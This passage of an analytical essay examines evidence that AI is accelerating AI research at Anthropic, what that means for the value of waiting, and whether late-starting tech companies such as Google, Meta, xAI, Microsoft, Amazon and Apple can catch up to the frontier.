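The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

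Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Progress comes from both more computing power and better software, so if computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve two and a half to three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times.

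OpenAI's figures show why such a large gain in labour can produce a much smaller gain in progress. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September the company's agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked. But OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

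Judgment is another bottleneck. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a researcher spends half their time coding and half deciding what to try, even instant coding can only double their output.

Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model of takeoff relied on a sudden rise in spending, divides the feedback into stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he most revises the link between better AI and more labour, which now looks much stronger than he had thought. He is less sure that labour can keep replacing computing power. A doubling of the pace rules out the strictest bottlenecks, but a shortage of chips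 for experiments could still slow progress later.

### What this does to the value of waiting

The table shows how much of a one-month head start the world gets back by the time the pace of progress has doubled. The last column gives the resulting break-even ratio of the value of later time to the value of present time.

| What sets the pace | Time regained | Value ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
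| A trend that depends only on the date | The whole month | 1 |
| Staff and chips that grow on their own schedule | Half a month | 2 |
| AI supplies 80% of the increase in pace | About five days | 6 |
| AI supplies all of the increase | None | No ratio is high enough |

In the third row, staff and chips alone would have raised the pace by only 20%, which shrinks the head start from a month to five sixths of a month. The 80% is METR's tentative figure for one company, so the row is only an illustration. But it suggests that with AI-assisted research, most of the time is no longer paid back, and the case for early entry depends on that repayment. If Davidson's shortage of chips arrives, progress will again depend on factories that run on their own schedule, and more of the time will be paid back.

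AI could also make later time more valuable. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could work on safety too. If it did so well, a month of safety work shortly before powerful AI arrives might achieve more than a year of it does now. The failed test designs are a bad sign for this hope, because designing tests of AI is safety work. If models learn to write better software well before they learn to judge what is dangerous, the last months before powerful AI will have too little of the safety work that was supposed to make them valuable.

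The feedback also changes which kind of entry matters most. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with chips, which it can use to run AI researchers and test their ideas, so their partial entry contributes directly to the feedback. An incumbent that trained its own models a year behind the best would have weaker AI researchers and would add much less. It might even slow the leaders down a little if it bid up the price of chips they needed.

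## Whether companies that start late can catch up

A large technology company that trains its own models does little to speed up AI progress while it stays a year behind the frontier, but it may catch up. If late starters can catch up quickly, they lose little by waiting, and a powerful new rival can appear with little warning. If they can't, the companies near the frontier now are roughly the ones governments will have to deal with when models become dangerous.

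### Turning points into months

Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models independently and combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, on which the best models now score a little over 60. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the index when it came out in February 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that it scored 30 on the harder version of the index in use by 30 September. Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the same scale. The best score rose by about 28 points in a little over seven months, or nearly four points a month, though points convert only roughly into time.

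The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In late October, Artificial Analysis switched to a new version of the index, which relies mostly on tests with hidden questions or answers. The table shows the gap between each model and Opus 5.5, which scored 58 on both versions.

| Model | Developer | Points behind on the old index | Points behind on the new index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 5 | 1 |
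| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 2 | At least 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 5 | 8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 3 | 12 |

Meta's score on the new index is inferred from the ranking. Artificial Analysis listed five models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, followed by Google's with a score of 50, so Meta's model scored no higher than 50 if it was included.

On the new index, OpenAI gained ground and the three companies behind the leaders lost ground, although the models were the same. Those three may have trained their models too closely to the public tests, or the new index may give more weight to science and coding, where OpenAI and Anthropic are strong.

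This is roughly where the six American incumbents stood in November and early December 2026. Except for xAI's, the spending figures are each company's total capital spending, most of which is unrelated to training its own models.

| Company | Start | Spending | Best model | Behind the leader by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Bought DeepMind 2014; first public chatbot 2023 | About $200 billion in 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | A few weeks |
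| Meta | First Llama model 2023; new laboratory 2025 | About $140 billion in 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | Two to four months |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 2023 | About $1 billion a month in 2025 | Grok 4.7, with 4.8 in training | About four months |
| Microsoft | First large in-house model 2025 | $116 billion in the year to June 2026 | MAI-Base-2, unfinished | Five months or more |
| Amazon | First Titan models 2023 | About $220 billion in 2026 | Ergo | Unknown |
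| Apple | Apple Intelligence 2024 | Under $13 billion in 2025 | Models developed with Google | Unknown |

### Google and xAI

Google started AI research early but was late to release products. In February 2024, 11 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Google released a model that was roughly as good. In November 2025 its Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the index, and Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Google's managers had declared a code red of their own three years earlier.

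Google then fell behind again. For more than seven months it released nothing above Flash, its cheaper class of models, and by September 2026 its best recent model was 17 points behind Opus 5.5, or more than four months by the rough conversion above. On 30 September it released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 12 points more than Google's earlier model and tied with GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, though only selected users could try it (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)). By 18 November Google's newest model, Neon, was third with a score of 61, behind models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released that month (Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026)).

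Google must have been working on Argon while outsiders thought it was falling behind, because it can't have closed a four-month gap in a day. The gap between released models therefore overstated how far behind it was. Google also had advantages that most late starters lack. It had designed its own AI chips for a decade, its researchers had invented the transformer, and it owned DeepMind. Its recovery is good evidence that a company with these advantages can catch up after a slow start in products, but weaker evidence that a company like Apple can.

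xAI is a better test, because it had almost nothing when Elon Musk founded it in March 2023 with a small team of researchers, many of them from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. By September 2024 it had switched on a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, which it said had taken 122 days to build. Grok 4 topped the index in July 2025, only 28 months after the company began. Bloomberg reported that xAI was then burning through about $1 billion a month.

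xAI did not stay on top, but for a few months it remained close behind the leading models. In July 2026 it was roughly level in coding with Opus 4.7, by then an older Anthropic model, according to 量子位's *马斯克Grok重回牌桌！新模型性能追平Opus更快还更省，Token直接砍到1/4* (2026). In August its next model, Grok 4.6, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an AI index (iClarified, *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index*, 2026). In September Musk said Grok 4.7 was level with Claude Opus 5.0, which had led the index in July (IT之家, *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI*, 2026).

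On 10 November Musk admitted that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)). Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, so even if Musk is right, xAI will have taken four or five months to match a model that Anthropic has already moved beyond.

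Musk also tends to miss the dates he predicts. In September he expected Grok 4.8 to finish training within the week, but eight weeks later it had only just begun reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices on scored tasks. One reason was that xAI had replaced standard training software with its own, written in C and C++ (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026)). If the new software is faster, it will help xAI make up some of the lost time.

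### Meta starts again

Meta is unusual in having caught up after a failure of its own. Its Llama 3.1 model came close to the leading models in July 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and Meta postponed the largest version. That June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million.

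The new laboratory released its first Muse model in April 2026. By 2 September its fourth version ranked third on the index, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Chen reported that only Opus 5.5 scored higher than Muse Wonder Full in October, which put Meta in second place about a year and a half after an embarrassing release.

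This looks less impressive on the new index, where the standard version of Muse Wonder scores 44, which is 15 points less than Gemini 4 Carbon scored at its launch (Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026)). That would put Meta nearly four months behind, though the more expensive Full version is probably closer. The gap also varies by task. On a test of office work, both Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7 beat Carbon, which was leading the index at the time.

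Meta also stopped giving its best models away as it caught up. Unlike the Llama models, neither version of Muse Wonder is free to download.

### Microsoft's unfinished model

In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman wanted Microsoft to stay a few months behind to save money. By 2026 he wanted to reach "the absolute frontier". In June he told Semafor that Microsoft had nearly caught up in six months. He answered critics who thought the leaders were out of reach by saying "we have the resources to make sure that we do catch up".

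On 15 October Microsoft announced that it had finished the first stage of training MAI-Base-2, its largest model so far. The run used 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, according to *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026). Microsoft used about half as many chips for its previous model (*mai 1*, technical note). Assuming a rental price of $5 per chip-hour, the new run's 14.6 million or so chip-hours would cost about $73 million, less than a thousandth of Microsoft's capital spending in the same financial year. The cost of the final run therefore does not keep large companies out. The costs of failed experiments before it, salaries, later stages of training and serving customers are harder to see and probably much larger.

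Suleyman told staff the same day that the model was better than the one behind GPT-5.6 and had needed only a quarter of the computing power. He based this on private tests and on technical information Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Few late starters have such detailed information about the models they are trying to match.

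In November, Suleyman reported that MAI-Base-2 had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test text, using log-perplexity, a measure that OpenAI had proposed developers publish. Log-perplexity tests how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each word or word fragment that actually comes next, so lower is better. A score of 0.819 means that MAI-Base-2 typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of about 44%. Suleyman described the model as "in the same ballpark" as the one behind GPT-5.6, a more modest claim than he had made to his staff (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*).

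Microsoft's score improved by 0.059 in one generation, from 0.878 to 0.819 (lower is better). OpenAI's best published score is about 0.76, for a model that produced breakthroughs in mathematics. Microsoft would need another improvement of about the same size to reach a point that OpenAI has already passed, and on this kind of scale each further step is usually harder than the one before.

The claim about computing power is more impressive, if it is true, but part of the saving comes from being late. The computing needed for a given ability falls by an estimated factor of about three to ten each year. At those rates, ordinary progress would cut the computing needed to a quarter in seven to 15 months. Microsoft trained its model at least a few months after OpenAI trained the one behind GPT-5.6, so it would have needed less computing even without any special skill.

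Nobody outside Microsoft can use MAI-Base-2 yet, and the company sells only its smaller, cheaper models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer, so by December Microsoft was about five months behind in releasing an equivalent product, and the gap will grow until it does.

### Amazon and Apple

Amazon invested in AI early but was slow to build strong models of its own. In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who runs its AI and chip work, conceded that its models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding tasks, and said he hoped Amazon would be among the leaders within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meanwhile, Amazon was investing $33 billion in Anthropic. In July it dropped most of its Nova models to focus on a single frontier model, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026).

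DeSantis presented the result, Ergo, at Amazon's annual cloud conference at the start of December. Amazon lets anyone download the model, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them at a time. In Amazon's own tests, Ergo came second on two benchmarks, behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了* (金, 2026).

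That probably does not put Amazon at the frontier. One of the two benchmarks, AutomationBench-AA, does not separate strong models from weak ones very well. Meta's Muse Ember does as well on it as Muse Wonder, which costs about 50 times as much per task and scores eight points more on the full index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon topped that benchmark in October, so Amazon seems to have left Google's models out of its comparison.

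Ergo is more convincing as a fast, cheap model. In its standard mode it produces more than 400 tokens (words or word fragments) a second, compared with about 110 for Gemini 4 Neon, and its output costs a fifth as much per token. It could also help fill the gap in American open-weight models that the House committee chairs described. Amazon's launches at the conference showed that it still wants to be more than a supplier of infrastructure (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*).

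Apple tried to catch up with its own models, then paid for Google's technology. In June 2025 it published tests in which people compared its largest model with others, and acknowledged that the model was behind GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 13 months earlier. In January 2026 it announced a multiyear partnership with Google, which Bloomberg had reported would cost about $1 billion a year. By that June, the partnership had produced models that were much better than Apple's earlier ones.

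Admirers of Apple's partnership with Google see it as patient. For less than a hundredth of Microsoft's yearly capital spending, Apple got access to technology that Microsoft is still struggling to match, and it can wait for models to get cheaper before deciding whether to build its own. Critics say the partnership makes Apple dependent on a competitor, because Google also makes Android, the main rival to the iPhone's software, and could one day charge more or offer less. Both are right, but Apple has not caught up. Its product is better, but it has not shown that it can train a frontier model, which would matter if the partnership ended.

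### What a late starter can borrow

Published research is the cheapest help for companies that start late. OpenAI did not explain how it trained its reasoning model o1, but four months after o1's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a comparable model. The leading companies publish far less than they did in 2017, when Google described the transformer, so late starters now learn more from Chinese developers than from the leaders.

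Open-weight models let a company skip the most expensive stage of training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its model on top of one from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. SpaceX later bought Cursor, whose records of how programmers work had already helped train Grok 4.5. But a company that builds on another model inherits its weaknesses, and the best open-weight models are well behind on the new index. In October, no model with downloadable weights scored above 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

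Distillation can help a late starter catch up further. In its original form, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next word, which teaches it more than the single right answer would. A company copying a competitor usually can't see those probabilities, so it sends the better model many questions and trains its own model to produce the same answers.

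In 2025, DeepSeek tested how well a small model can learn by imitating a larger one. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, so that the copy had to find its own way of solving problems. It trained another copy on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the first copy got 47% right and the second got 73%. At least for a small model, training on a larger model's examples was cheaper and worked better than reinforcement learning.

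Distillation is less useful for overtaking a competitor than for catching up. The student model can learn only what the questions put to the teacher model cover, and by the time it has finished, the teacher's developer has usually moved on to a newer model. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style much better than its knowledge, and that human judges often failed to notice. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, so a similar weakness could explain why Moonshot's Kimi lost so much ground when Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot had less computing power.

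The leading companies try to prevent distillation by forbidding it in their terms of service, hiding most of their models' reasoning and closing suspicious accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. An American incumbent that did the same would probably end up in court. A company can instead pay for permission. The Information reported that Apple's agreement with Google lets Apple distil Gemini into smaller models for its devices.

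Hiring has helped nearly all the late starters. Ali Farhadi, who used to run the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, and Microsoft has since recruited more of the institute's researchers. Farhadi describes self-sufficiency as a long-term mission (Foley 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). But companies often lose staff to one another, and Apple's restraint had made its staff easy to recruit. Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's models, left for Meta in July 2025 for a package reportedly worth more than $200 million.

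One advantage large companies have over start-ups is that they already have customers. In July Microsoft took a model it had trained to write code in GitHub Copilot and trained it further on work in Excel. It reported that the resulting model matched GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks and cost less to run (Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026)). Microsoft can find out which tasks are common and concentrate on those because hundreds of millions of people use its software. But existing customers don't guarantee a lead. Microsoft was selling Copilot before most of its competitors had anything similar, and programmers still left it for Claude Code and Cursor.

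### Chips, power and long contracts

Money helps a late entrant less if its competitors have already reserved the chips. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, and Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's chips. Contracts like these fund new data centres but also reserve their capacity in advance. A company that enters in 2027 can't rent capacity that is already booked until 2030.

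In October 2025 OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft has promised much of its capacity to a company it is trying to catch. Amazon and Google have made similar promises to Anthropic. Each cloud company has to choose between using its chips to train its own models and renting them to a leading AI company for a fairly certain profit. It gives up little profit for a single training run like that of MAI-Base-2, but the loss becomes serious when it also wants to run thousands of experiments and serve millions of users.

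A large technology company that designs its own chips depends less on Nvidia. Google has done this longest, and Amazon announced another of its own AI chips alongside Ergo (Haranas 2026, in *AWS re:Invent 2026*). Designing chips in-house does not end the shortage, because nearly all of these companies rely on the same few factories to make their chips.

Power can take even longer to arrange than chips, since a large new grid connection often takes years. xAI avoided the wait in Memphis by bringing in dozens of gas turbines. It ran many of them before it had permits, which angered nearby residents worried about pollution. Most incumbents would hesitate to do that, and a company that waits for permits may need a year or two longer than xAI did.

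The amount of computing needed also keeps growing. Suleyman told developers in June that the computing used to train frontier models had grown a trillionfold in 15 years, and that he expected another thousandfold increase in the next few (Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026)). The past growth works out to about sixfold a year, and at that rate another thousandfold would take a little under four years. A run using a thousand times as much computing as Microsoft's would need 16 million of the same chips for 38 days. Later chips will be faster, so fewer will be needed, but a company with few data centres would still have to build an enormous amount. Apple has few data centres and runs its most advanced model in Google's cloud.

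### Leaders with faster research

A late starter that is six months behind must improve 1.5 times as fast as the leader to catch up within a year. Google and Meta have managed something like this. Catching up gets much harder if the leader's own AI speeds up its research. METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled suggests this is happening.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and doubles its pace, while the follower keeps its old pace. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the follower has made one. The follower is now where the leader was nine months earlier, so the gap has grown from six months to nine. After two years, it is 15 months. To catch up within the first year, the follower would have had to progress at two and a half times its old pace.

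A company that starts late can also use AI to work faster, because it can buy most of the same help that the leaders have. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models that speed up their own programmers. A leader has exclusive use only of the models it hasn't released yet, which may give it an advantage of a few months rather than a permanent one. If leaders begin to keep their best research models to themselves for longer, whether for safety or for profit, late starters will lose this help.

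It is not clear from recent months that the leaders are pulling away. Google returned to the top three while Anthropic was speeding up, although Google has strong models to help with its own research. xAI fell further behind over the same period, but Musk blames at least part of that on rewritten software. Artificial Analysis changed the tests for its new index, so the widening gap there is weak evidence of a growing lead.

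### How much six companies can prove

Two of the six companies, Google and xAI, have reached the top of the index after starting behind. Even if the six were a random sample of rich late starters, the true success rate could be anywhere between 4% and 78%. The sample is also skewed, because people follow these companies for their enormous size or their success, and hardly anyone counts those that trained a mediocre model and gave up. IBM was famous for AI in 2011, when its Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it is nowhere near the frontier now. Inflection had a large cluster of chips and well-known founders, but it lasted about two years as a serious competitor.

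The cases also can't be used to separate the effect of starting late from the effect of being rich. All six companies had access to billions of dollars and could hire people who had already trained large models elsewhere. A company without either would probably do worse, whenever it started.

A single case can disprove a claim that something is impossible. xAI shows that a company could go from nothing to first place in 28 months, so the number of serious competitors was not settled by 2023. It doesn't show that Apple could do the same from 2027. When xAI began, 100,000 chips were enough for one of the largest data centres in the world, and AI did little of the research. If Apple started in January 2027 and matched xAI's time exactly, it would catch up in May 2029, and nobody can describe today what the leading models will be like then.

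None of the six has held first place for long. Google and xAI each led and then fell months behind, so a company that catches up has to keep spending to stay level. Some of the incumbents now near the frontier may decide that the spending isn't worth it.

Competitors and governments can expect a year or more of warning that a new rival is building, but perhaps only weeks of warning that it has succeeded. Outsiders could see xAI's data centre in Memphis well before Grok 4 came out, and the press reported Amazon's plan for a single frontier model four months before Ergo. It is much harder to tell in advance how good the model will be. Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2 only after its 38 days of training were over.
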